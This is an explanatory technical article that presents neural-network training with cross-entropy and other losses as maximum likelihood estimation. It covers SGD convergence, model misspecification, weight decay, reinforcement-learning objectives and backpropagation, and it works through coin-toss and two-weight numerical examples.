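# Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent as maximum likelihood estimation, and their origins in stochastic approximation

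## Likelihood, gradients and noisy steps: the background

Most neural networks learn by maximum likelihood estimation, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the network until the network gives high probability to the examples in a data set. Backpropagation computes how this probability would change if each number changed slightly, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly adjusts the numbers using noisy estimates of that information. SGD belongs to an older family of statistical methods, stochastic approximation, which solve equations involving functions that can be observed only with random error.

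Fisher introduced maximum likelihood in *On the mathematical foundations of theoretical statistics* (1922), though Aldrich (1997), in *R.A. Fisher and the making of maximum likelihood 1912-1922*, dates the numerical procedure to a decade earlier. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the first stochastic approximation method in 1951. David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation in 1986.

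### From a probability model to a loss

A probability model is a rule that gives a probability to each possible outcome. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the rule. A model of a coin needs one parameter, the probability θ of heads, while a large language model has billions and gives a probability to each possible next word.

If we hold the data fixed and vary the parameters, the probability that the model gives to the data becomes a function of the parameters, called the likelihood. (For continuous measurements, such as heights, a probability density replaces the probability.) The likelihood of θ = 0.7 is the probability of the data if θ were 0.7. This differs from the probability that θ is 0.7, which also depends on how plausible each value was before the tosses.

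Suppose ten tosses of a coin give seven heads and three tails, in some particular order. If the tosses are independent, their probabilities multiply:

L(θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³

This is about 0.00098 for a fair coin, 0.00222 at θ = 0.7 and 0.00048 at θ = 0.9. The derivative is θ⁶(1 − θ)²(7 − 10θ), which is zero at 0, 0.7 and 1. The data would be impossible at 0 and 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value with the highest likelihood, is 0.7, the observed proportion of heads. Dive into Deep Learning's *Maximum Likelihood* does the same calculation for nine heads and four tails and gets 9/13, again the proportion of heads.

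With more data, the product becomes too small for a computer to store. Suppose a model gives each of 32,000 possible words a probability of 1/32,000. After about seventy words, the product is smaller than the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold, and the computer stores zero. Taking logarithms solves this by turning the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 1/32,000 is −10.37, an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), and the logarithms for a thousand such words add up to about −10,370, which a computer can store easily. The logarithm also rises whenever its argument rises, so the parameter value that maximises the likelihood also maximises its logarithm.

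Two more changes are conventions. Optimisation software usually minimises, so one puts a minus sign in front, and one divides by the number of examples n so that data sets of different sizes give comparable figures. The result is the average negative log-likelihood:

J(θ) = −(1/n) [ln p(x₁ | θ) + … + ln p(xₙ | θ)]

Here p(xᵢ | θ) is the probability of example i under the model. For the coin,

J(θ) = −0.7 ln θ − 0.3 ln(1 − θ)

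which is 0.693 at θ = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.611 at θ = 0.7, and is back up to 0.765 at θ = 0.9.

Many loss functions in machine learning are negative log-likelihoods for one kind of data or another, so minimising them is maximum likelihood estimation. *Maximum likelihood estimation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, describes all of machine learning this way and gives the training of ChatGPT as an example. That is too broad, since reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, maximises a reward instead.

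The training loss is the average loss over the observed examples. We usually care more about the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, uses the older names, empirical risk and expected risk. The two losses can be lowest at different parameter values. If the coin is fair, seven heads in ten was luck, and the population loss is lowest at 0.5, where it equals 0.693. The estimate 0.7 has a lower loss than 0.5 on the ten tosses, but its expected loss on future tosses is 0.780.

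### Going downhill, with and without noise

For the coin, one can find the minimum with a line of algebra. A network has no such formula, so one starts somewhere and improves the parameters in steps. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its negative points in the direction of steepest descent. Gradient descent repeats one update:

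new θ = old θ − α × (gradient at old θ)

The positive number α is the step size, or learning rate. The coin's gradient simplifies to (θ − 0.7) / (θ(1 − θ)). Starting from 0.5 with α = 0.1, the gradient is −0.8 and θ moves to 0.58, then to 0.629, then to 0.660. The moves shrink as the slope flattens. With α = 0.5, the first move overshoots to 0.9 and the second takes θ to −0.21, which is not a valid probability.

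Each of these steps uses every example, which is easy with ten tosses but takes a lot of computation with a billion documents. SGD draws examples at random and uses their gradient to estimate the full one. At θ = 0.5, a single head has gradient −2 and a single tail has gradient +2. Heads make up seven tenths of the data, so the average over random draws is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.8, which equals the full gradient. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, though any single draw can be far off. In practice, SGD averages the gradient over a small group of examples, called a minibatch. If the draws are independent, a minibatch four times as large halves the typical error.

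The noise remains at the minimum. At θ = 0.7 the full gradient is zero, but the gradient is −1.43 for a single head and +3.33 for a single tail. With α = 0.1, the next step takes θ to 0.843 or 0.367. So SGD with a constant step size keeps jumping around the minimum even when it starts there, and much of the theory concerns how fast to shrink the steps.

The shape of the loss matters as much as the noise. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The coin's loss is convex and shaped like a single bowl. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, and every stationary point of a convex function is a lowest point. A non-convex function can also have stationary points that are maxima, local minima higher than the lowest one, or saddle points, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

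A small change in how a model is parameterized can make its loss non-convex. Network parameters can usually be any real number, so we can write the coin's bias as θ = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the log-odds of heads. The loss is still convex in w, with its minimum at w = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If we then split w into a product of two weights, w = ab, we get a tiny two-layer network with the same data and the same best attainable loss. The loss now has minima at a = b ≈ 0.92 and a = b ≈ −0.92, but halfway between them, at a = b = 0, it is 0.693, which is higher than at either minimum. The loss is therefore not convex in a and b, because a convex function is never higher at the midpoint between two points than at both of them.

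The halfway point is a saddle. Its gradient is zero, and the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign but rises if they move with opposite signs. The saddle is strict because the curvature is negative in a downhill direction. Gradient descent that starts there never leaves. With small steps, it also converges there from nearby points on the line a = −b, but from any other nearby point it eventually moves away.

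Real networks multiply weights across many layers. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes training them as a highly nonlinear, non-convex problem for which finding a global optimum is intractable.

### Objective, derivative and update rule

Training a network involves a quantity to minimise, a method of computing its derivative, and a rule that uses the derivative to update the parameters. Here these are the negative log-likelihood, backpropagation and SGD. People often blur the three by saying that a network "learns by backpropagation". Lecture slides from Northeastern University (2023) call backpropagation "not a learning method, but a computational trick", but a few lines later they blur the distinction by describing backpropagation algorithms as SGD algorithms with the chain rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) more carefully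 describes backpropagation as a way of organising the chain rule to compute many partial derivatives efficiently.

With the coin one can swap each part and leave the others alone.

If we code a head as 1 and a tail as 0, minimising the average squared distance between θ and the tosses still gives 0.7, but minimising the average absolute distance gives 1. Gradient descent works in both cases, provided we keep θ between 0 and 1, but only some objectives lead to the maximum likelihood estimate.

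The derivative can also be approximated by changing θ slightly in both directions and dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two points. For the coin, using 0.501 and 0.499 gives −0.8 to five decimal places. As FAU's *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* point out, this works even for a software module whose code one cannot see. However, it takes two evaluations of the loss for every parameter, while backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

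Newton's method and AdaGrad, which Weissmann covers, change the update rule but not the value of θ that minimizes the loss. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. At θ = 0.5 the coin's gradient is −0.8 and its curvature is 4, so Newton's method moves θ up by 0.2 and reaches 0.7 in one step. AdaGrad shrinks the step size as past gradients accumulate.

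Gradient descent doesn't work with every objective. For example, it can't directly minimize the fraction of examples that a classifier gets wrong, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves that fraction unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The distinction also matters when reading theorems. Classical results on the precision of maximum likelihood estimates concern the objective and don't establish whether SGD finds the estimate. Convergence results for SGD usually assume that the gradients are correct on average, regardless of how one computes them.

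### What "converges" can mean

Two runs of SGD on the same data usually take different paths because they draw different examples. A claim that SGD converges is therefore a claim about probabilities, and it can be stronger or weaker. We write eₖ for the error after k steps, for example the distance from θ to 0.7.

Convergence in probability means that the chance that eₖ exceeds any given tolerance goes to zero as k grows. Convergence in mean square means that the average of eₖ² over all possible runs goes to zero. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, the error in a single run goes to zero. Both mean-square and almost sure convergence imply convergence in probability, but neither implies the other.

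Two artificial examples show why. Let the errors at different steps be independent, and let eₖ be 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise. The mean square is 1/k, which goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so almost every run has infinitely many errors of size 1. Now let eₖ be k with probability 1/k² and 0 otherwise. The mean square is 1 at every step, but the sum of 1/k² is finite, so almost every run has only finitely many nonzero errors.

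Someone who trains one network would want almost sure convergence, since it applies to the run they have. Robbins and Monro proved mean-square convergence for their method, and Julius Blum proved almost sure convergence in 1954. The distinction still matters in current work. Louzi (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited*, points out that an earlier proof, which showed that the expected size of the gradient vanishes, gives only convergence in probability for the gradient itself. Theorems also differ in which parameters they cover. Some results concern an average over the whole run, while *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) stresses that its guarantee covers the last iterate, which is the one people use in practice.

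Convergence can mean that the gradient tends to zero, that the parameters settle, or that the loss reaches its lowest value. These do not always happen together, even in a model of a coin toss.

Suppose all ten tosses were heads. In terms of the log-odds w, the average negative log-likelihood is ln(1 + e^(−w)), a function that Louzi uses as an example. It decreases towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so no maximum likelihood estimate exists in this parameterisation. Under the usual conditions on step sizes, the gradient and the loss both tend to zero while w tends to infinity.

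The two-weight coin can also fail in the opposite way. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there with a loss of 0.693, even though other weights give a loss of 0.611.

Weissmann proves that if the parameters in gradient descent converge and the step sizes add up to infinity, then the limit is a stationary point. The condition on step sizes is necessary because the parameters could otherwise converge partway down a slope. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2025), convergence of the loss values implies that the gradient goes to zero when the stationary points form finitely many connected pieces, but general losses require an extra condition on the noise. Convergence of the loss also doesn't guarantee that the parameters converge. The two-weight coin reaches its lowest loss everywhere on the curve ab ≈ 0.85, so the loss alone doesn't determine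 which a and b training will end with.

Louzi uses "weak convergence" to mean that the gradient goes to zero almost surely, and "global convergence" to mean that the parameters converge almost surely to a stationary point. That point may be a saddle, so "global convergence" does not mean that training finds the global minimum, though a reader could easily take it that way.

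## Writing the training loss as a negative log-likelihood

The coin model gave every toss the same probability of heads, whereas a neural network usually computes a probability distribution over the output y that depends on an input x, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs given their inputs, and the loss on one example is −ln p(y | x, θ). The formula for this loss depends on which kind of distribution the network's numbers are chosen to describe, and the familiar loss functions correspond to different choices.

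### Measurements, yes-or-no answers and classes

Suppose y is a real number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and we treat the network's output f as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. Minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density is

−ln p(y | x, θ) = (y − f)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The second term does not depend on f, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the squared error. The value of σ only rescales the gradient. (A network that predicts σ as well has to keep both terms, because otherwise it could push the loss towards zero by making σ enormous.)

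The Gaussian assumption makes large misses extremely improbable, so a few outliers can dominate the fit. With σ = 1, a miss of 3 degrees adds 4.5 to the loss and a miss of 6 degrees adds 18. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails and leads to the absolute error |y − f| instead of the squared error.

For a yes-or-no output, we code yes as 1 and no as 0. The network computes a real number v, the logit, and the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) turns it into a probability of yes. The loss is the binary cross-entropy:

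−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

This is the coin's loss with p now depending on the input. For a network with several yes-or-no outputs, we add up their losses, which assumes that the outputs are independent given the input. This works for a patient who may have several diseases at once, but not for a photograph that belongs to exactly one of N classes, because the outputs of separate sigmoids need not add up to one.

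Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms* (1990), solved this with a function he named softmax. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

pⱼ = e^(vⱼ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

If three classes have logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second class is the true one, the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability, or 1.408.

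The gradient is simple. If c is the true class, the loss equals

−v_c + ln(e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to vⱼ is pⱼ, and the term −v_c contributes −1 for the true class only. The gradient here is therefore (0.665, 0.245 − 1, 0.090) = (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), which is the prediction minus the target (0, 1, 0). If we could move the logits directly, one step with α = 1 would take them to (1.335, 1.755, −0.090) and raise the probability of the true class from 0.245 to 0.551. In a real network the logits depend on weights in many layers, and backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to those weights.

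Prediction minus target is also the gradient for a sigmoid with binary cross-entropy, and for a Gaussian mean with σ = 1.

### Why cross-entropy replaced squared error

In the 1980s people who trained networks with backpropagation usually minimised squared error, even when the targets were zeros and ones. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and following the gradient of the log-likelihood instead. Their example was medical diagnosis, with symptoms as inputs and diseases as outputs. Backpropagation could compute this gradient as quickly as the squared-error gradient.

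In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton gave the same interpretation and credited Richard Golden with showing that minimizing squared error is maximum likelihood estimation for Gaussian outputs. That likelihood assumes Gaussian noise around the target, although the target can only be 0 or 1.

The choice between cross-entropy and squared error matters most when a network assigns a very low probability to the correct answer. Suppose a sigmoid output is 0.01 and the target is 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient at the logit is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Under the squared error ½(p − y)², the chain rule multiplies −0.99 by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p) = 0.0099, giving about −0.0098. This gradient is about a hundred times smaller, even though a large correction is needed. Hinton gives the example of an output that should be 1 and rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. Its squared distance from 1 falls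 only from 0.9998 to 0.9980, while the cross-entropy falls by ln 10, or about 2.3.

Baum and Wilczek also argued that cross-entropy keeps improving the network on examples it already gets nearly right. For a target of 0 and an output of ε, they compared derivatives with respect to the output, which have size 2ε for squared error and 1/(1 − ε) for the log-likelihood. This overstates the difference, because the weight updates also depend on the sigmoid's derivative. The derivatives with respect to the logit are about 2ε² and ε, or 0.0002 and 0.01 when ε = 0.01. Both approach zero as ε shrinks, but the squared-error derivative does so much faster.

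Solla, Levin and Fleisher, in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, compared squared error with cross-entropy (which they called relative entropy) on the contiguity problem, a small artificial task, and found that cross-entropy markedly reduced learning times. At least one later experiment partly contradicted this, with squared error taking less time to reach solutions that did well on new data.

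One reason to expect mixed results is that, as Bridle noted, the expected squared error is also lowest when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. A network flexible enough to represent those probabilities therefore has the same ideal solution under either loss. The choice of loss affects how quickly gradient descent moves towards that solution, and which approximation the network ends up with if it can't reach it.

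### The probability of a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The product rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_(T−1))

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. This factorization holds for any distribution and does not assume that words are independent. The negative logarithm of the product is a sum of next-token losses, each a softmax cross-entropy over the vocabulary. Training a model to predict the next token is therefore maximum likelihood estimation for entire texts.

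The context in each factor is the real text up to that point. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a drawback of this in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's responses. The student may predict well when continuing the teacher's text but badly when continuing its own, as it must when generating a response.

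Fine-tuning on example conversations uses the same sum but often leaves out the user's words. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrains versions of the open model OLMo 2, includes only the tokens of the assistant's replies in the sum at this stage. The likelihood is then the probability of the replies given the prompts.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the total loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.605, the average is 1.535 and the perplexity is 4.64. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k, so the model in the example is about as uncertain as one choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

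Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. If another model splits the same text into six tokens and still gives it a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is only 2.15. Perplexities are therefore comparable only when the models use the same tokens. To compare models that use different tokens, one can divide each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text.

### Entropy plus divergence

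How low can the loss go? Let p be the distribution that the data come from and q the model's distribution. For any outcome y,

−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln(p(y)/q(y))

Averaging over outcomes drawn from p gives

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the average of −ln p(y). It measures how unpredictable the data are and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, KL(p ‖ q), is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) prove this from the convexity of −ln.

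For a fair coin the entropy is 0.693. The estimate of 0.7 from the ten tosses had an expected loss of 0.780, so the divergence is 0.087. More tosses would tend to bring the estimate closer to 0.5 and shrink the 0.087, but no model can predict a fair coin with a lower expected loss than 0.693. (For continuous measurements the entropy can be negative, so a negative loss there is not a sign of a mistake.)

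Huang and colleagues apply the same identity to the training loss, with the empirical distribution of the data set in place of p, which gives a much lower floor. If the data set has a billion distinct documents of 1,000 tokens each, the empirical distribution gives each document a probability of one in a billion, so its entropy is ln 10⁹ = 20.7 per document, or about 0.02 per token. A model that reached this floor would have memorised the collection and would give zero probability to all other documents. Its population loss would be infinite if p gave any of them a positive probability.

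*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) studies how often each token follows a given string in the training data. If the model is unrestricted, predicting those frequencies minimises the training loss, just as predicting the observed proportion of heads did for the coin. But most long strings occur only once, and the training loss is then lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the token that followed. Minimising the training loss perfectly is therefore a poor way to get a low population loss, and a language model is useful because it shares parameters between contexts.

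### When no parameter value is right

The model may not be able to represent the true distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied how maximum likelihood behaves in that case. He credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first considering whether the estimate still converges, and described conditions under which it approaches a well-defined limit as the amount of data grows.

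That limit, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter, is the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. As the number of independent examples grows, the average loss at each parameter value approaches the expected loss there. The entropy in the identity above is the same for every parameter value, so the value with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest divergence. The Stanford notes state the result for a model in which this minimum is unique, and refer to White for the regularity conditions.

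The closest distribution can still be wrong, as when the data are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and we fit an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λx). The expected loss, λ − ln λ, reaches its minimum of 1 at λ = 1. The entropy of the data is ln 2 = 0.693, so a divergence of 0.307 remains however much data we collect. The fitted distribution has the correct mean of 1, but it assigns a probability of 13.5% to values above 2, which never occur.

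White therefore warned that the estimate may not be consistent for the quantity one cares about. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the pseudo-true parameter as the actual target of the fitting procedure. Standard errors can also be wrong. With 100 observations in the example, the usual formula gives 0.1 for λ, while the corrected formula in the Stanford notes gives about 0.058.

The choice of likelihood matters more when the model is wrong. Bridle described a speech problem with ten classes and two measurements per sound. The conventional method fitted a Gaussian to the sounds in each class by maximum likelihood, which put its centre at the class average. Bridle then moved the centres to raise the probability of the correct labels given the sounds. Accuracy on unseen data rose from 68% to 78%. Both methods modelled each class with a Gaussian, but the second minimised the divergence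 between the true and modelled probabilities of the labels, which is what a classifier needs.

White (1989) later applied statistical theory directly to neural networks in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, on the premise that their learning procedures are inherently statistical techniques. The theorem must be applied carefully to networks because many weight settings can give the same distribution, as with the two-weight coin. Even if one distribution is closest to the truth, there may be no single pseudo-true parameter.

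### What departs from pure likelihood

Modern training adds several things to the likelihood, and later stages may replace it.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the average loss. One can interpret the penalty as a prior, a distribution over which weights are plausible before seeing the data. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, maximising the likelihood times the prior gives this penalty with λ = 1/(nτ²). For the coin, a prior with τ = 1 on the log-odds lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.64 after seven heads in ten. After ten heads in ten, it gives an estimate of 0.84, while the likelihood alone has no maximum at any finite log-odds.

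This interpretation fits large language models badly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion training tokens and a weight decay of 0.1. Putting those figures into the formula, with each token counted as an example, gives a τ below one millionth, which is implausible as a belief about weights. The formula doesn't strictly apply either, since the optimisers in the report transform the gradient but apply the decay separately. In practice, people choose the weight decay by what works. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared several values and found that the one with the lowest held-out pretraining loss was sometimes the customary 0.1 and sometimes larger.

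Label smoothing takes part of the target probability, say a tenth, and spreads it evenly over the classes, so (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). For the logits (2, 1, 0), the gradient becomes (0.632, −0.689, 0.057), which is still the prediction minus the target. The loss is now lowest at finite logits, with the true class's logit 3.33 above the others. Baum and Wilczek described a cruder, earlier practice of replacing targets of 1 and 0 with ad hoc values such as 0.8 and 0.2, because a sigmoid can't output exactly 1 or 0. Smoothing amounts to maximum likelihood on data with some labels randomly reassigned, so if the original labels were reliable, the fitted probabilities are too close to uniform.

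Other added terms help with the training process itself. *DeepSeek-V4* adds a loss for predicting an additional token further ahead, with a weight of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 near the end. It also adds a balance loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to stop the model from sending too many tokens of one sequence to the same few of its specialised subnetworks. The OLMo 2 recipe includes a "z-loss" to keep the softmax's denominator from drifting far from 1. Its configuration file sets the weight to 0.00001, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that the training code used 0.0001 instead. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the z-loss with the larger weight adds only 0.0006 to a loss of 1.408.

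Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes the objective more. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares fine-tuning, which maximises the log-probability of stored responses, with reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward of responses that the model generates itself. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses only tasks that can be checked this way, which avoids training a separate reward model whose errors could dominate the gradient.

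The gradients are still closely related. In reinforcement learning, each sampled response contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model trains only on its own correct answers. Huang and colleagues make the connection more precise. Let ρ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of ρ over prompts, while a variant called MaxRL maximises the average of ln ρ, the log-likelihood of the event that the answer is correct. The gradient of ln ρ is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ, so MaxRL multiplies the gradient by 100 on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and by 2 on one that it solves half the time.

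*DeepSeek-V4* uses reinforcement learning to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merges them by training a single student on more than ten teachers. The merging stage minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), averaged over the student's own responses. Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

The direction of the divergence can change which student is best. Suppose a teacher gives probability 0.495 to each of two good answers and 0.01 to a bad one. Student A gives the three answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while student B gives each one third. The divergence from teacher to student is 1.59 for A and 0.36 for B, so maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers favors B, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. In the reverse direction, the divergence is 0.63 for A and 0.91 for B, which favors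 A, the student that almost always gives the same good answer.

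## Computing the gradient by backpropagation

With cross-entropy loss and a softmax or sigmoid output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target. But SGD updates the weights, most of which are many layers before the logits. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight by working backward from the logits, one layer at a time.

### The backward recursion

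Suppose a network has K layers. Layer k multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a matrix of weights Wₖ and applies a fixed function φ, such as tanh, to each entry of the result:

aₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁

hₖ = φ(aₖ)

The input x is h₀, and the entries of a_K in the last layer are the logits. The forward pass computes these values in order and ends with J, which here is the loss on a single example.

The error signal δₖ is the list of derivatives of J with respect to the entries of aₖ. We already have it at the logits. Now suppose we know δₖ₊₁ and want δₖ. A unit in layer k affects the loss only through the units that it feeds in layer k + 1. If its output rises slightly, the input of each of those units rises by that amount times the connecting weight, and the loss changes in proportion to that unit's error signal. Adding up these effects gives the derivative with respect to the unit's output.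 Multiplying by the slope of φ then gives the derivative with respect to its input. For the whole layer at once,

δₖ = φ′(aₖ) ⊙ (Wₖ₊₁ᵀδₖ₊₁)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (If φ has a kink, the software simply picks a slope there.)

The weights come out along the way. A weight from unit i to unit j multiplies the output of unit i, so its derivative is the error signal of j times the output of i:

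gradient for Wₖ = δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ

For a minibatch, we average these gradients over the examples.

### A network with two weights

Take one input x = 1, one hidden unit h = tanh(w₁x), and an output probability p = sigmoid(w₂h). The target is 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The forward pass gives

h = tanh(0.5) = 0.4621

v = w₂h = 0.4621

p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) = 0.6135

J = −ln p = 0.4885

The backward pass starts at the logit v, where the error signal is 0.6135 − 1 = −0.3865. The weight w₂ multiplies h, so its gradient is −0.3865 × 0.4621 = −0.179.

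To compute the gradient for w₁, we pass the error signal back through w₂ and the tanh. Multiplying it by w₂ = 1 leaves it at −0.3865. Multiplying by the slope of tanh, 1 − h² = 0.7864, gives an error signal of −0.304 at the hidden unit. The gradient for w₁ is this error signal times the input, which is 1, so it is also −0.304.

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A step of size 0.5 takes w₁ to 0.652 and w₂ to 1.089, and the loss falls to 0.429. Linear extrapolation from the gradient gives a fall of 0.062, but the actual fall is 0.060 because the slope flattens along the way.

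### Checking the gradient

We can check the gradient for w₁ without any calculus. If we leave w₂ alone and change w₁ by 0.01 in each direction, the loss is 0.485530 at w₁ = 0.51 and 0.491609 at w₁ = 0.49. The central difference is

(0.485530 − 0.491609)/0.02 = −0.30395

which agrees with backpropagation. A one-sided difference, from 0.50 to 0.51, gives −0.3018, which is noticeably worse.

Programmers call this comparison gradient checking and use it to test code. If someone left out the slope of tanh when writing the backward pass, the program would return −0.386 for w₁, which is 27% too large in magnitude, and the check would reveal the error. Watching the loss would not reveal it, because a step with the wrong gradient still lowers the loss. One such step takes the loss to 0.419, compared with 0.429 for the correct gradient.

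The size of the change has to balance two errors, described in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015). Truncation error comes from the curvature of the loss between the two points and shrinks as the points get closer. Round-off error comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers and grows as the points get closer. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.4885 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With a change of 10⁻⁶ in w₁, the two losses differ by only about twenty of those gaps, so rounding the losses can shift the answer by 5%. People therefore usually run the check in 64-bit arithmetic. Because the check is slow, they usually run it on only a handful of weights.

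### Any sequence of operations

In real networks, some connections skip layers, and the same weight can be used in many places, as when a language model applies the same matrices to every token. The recursion still works if we apply it to single operations instead of layers.

Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, treats a computation as a list of values u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each new value comes from applying an elementary operation, such as a multiplication or an exponential, to earlier values. Let ūⱼ be the derivative of the final result with respect to uⱼ. Then

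ūⱼ = sum of ūᵢ × ∂uᵢ/∂uⱼ, over every uᵢ that uses uⱼ directly

We set ū to 1 for the final result and work back to the beginning of the list. This procedure is called reverse-mode differentiation, and backpropagation applies it to a neural network's loss.

Baydin and colleagues differentiate y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Each variable appears in two terms, so its derivative is the sum of two contributions. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product contributes 5, giving 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −cos 5 = −0.284, giving 1.716. One backward sweep finds both derivatives. The derivative for a weight that acts on every token is also a sum, with one contribution from each use.

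One could also compute a derivative by multiplying the derivatives along each path from a weight to the loss and adding up the products, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with ten layers of 100 units, 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ paths connect a given unit in the first layer to a given unit in the tenth. The recursion adds up the products wherever paths meet, so it goes from the tenth layer back to the first with nine multiplications by a 100 × 100 matrix, or about 90,000 multiplications of single numbers.

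Writing out a formula for the derivative can cause a similar problem, which Baydin and colleagues call expression swell. Reverse mode works with the numbers from one run of the program instead of building a formula, so the program can contain loops and branches.

### What a gradient costs

Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who said in 1982 that computing a function of n variables together with its gradient, if done carefully, usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Wolfe complained that many people believed the ratio was about n + 1. That ratio is right for one-sided finite differences, which need one extra function evaluation per variable.

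The general result is that

cost of gradient ≤ ω × cost of function

where ω depends on the set of elementary operations and on how one counts the cost, but not on the number of variables. The argument goes operation by operation. Take a multiplication c = ab. In the backward pass, it adds c̄b to ā and c̄a to b̄, which takes two more multiplications. One multiplication forward and two back makes three, and Griewank gives ω = 3 when one counts only multiplications. Every other elementary operation also has a backward step that costs at most a fixed multiple of the forward one, so the bound holds for the sum. Baydin and colleagues put the constant below 6 in all cases and typically between 2 and 3.

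Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication by weight matrices. The forward pass multiplies Wₖ by hₖ₋₁. The backward pass needs one product to pass the error signal down and another to get the weight gradient, so it takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The research group EleutherAI gives the standard rule for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, as about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The first layer needs only the weight gradient, because training doesn't use the gradient with respect to the input data, so Epoch AI gives a backward-to-forward ratio of 1:1 there and 2:1 in later layers.

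For a model with a billion parameters, this rule gives 6 billion operations per token to compute the loss and its whole gradient. One-sided finite differences would take a billion extra forward passes, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and would give a less accurate gradient.

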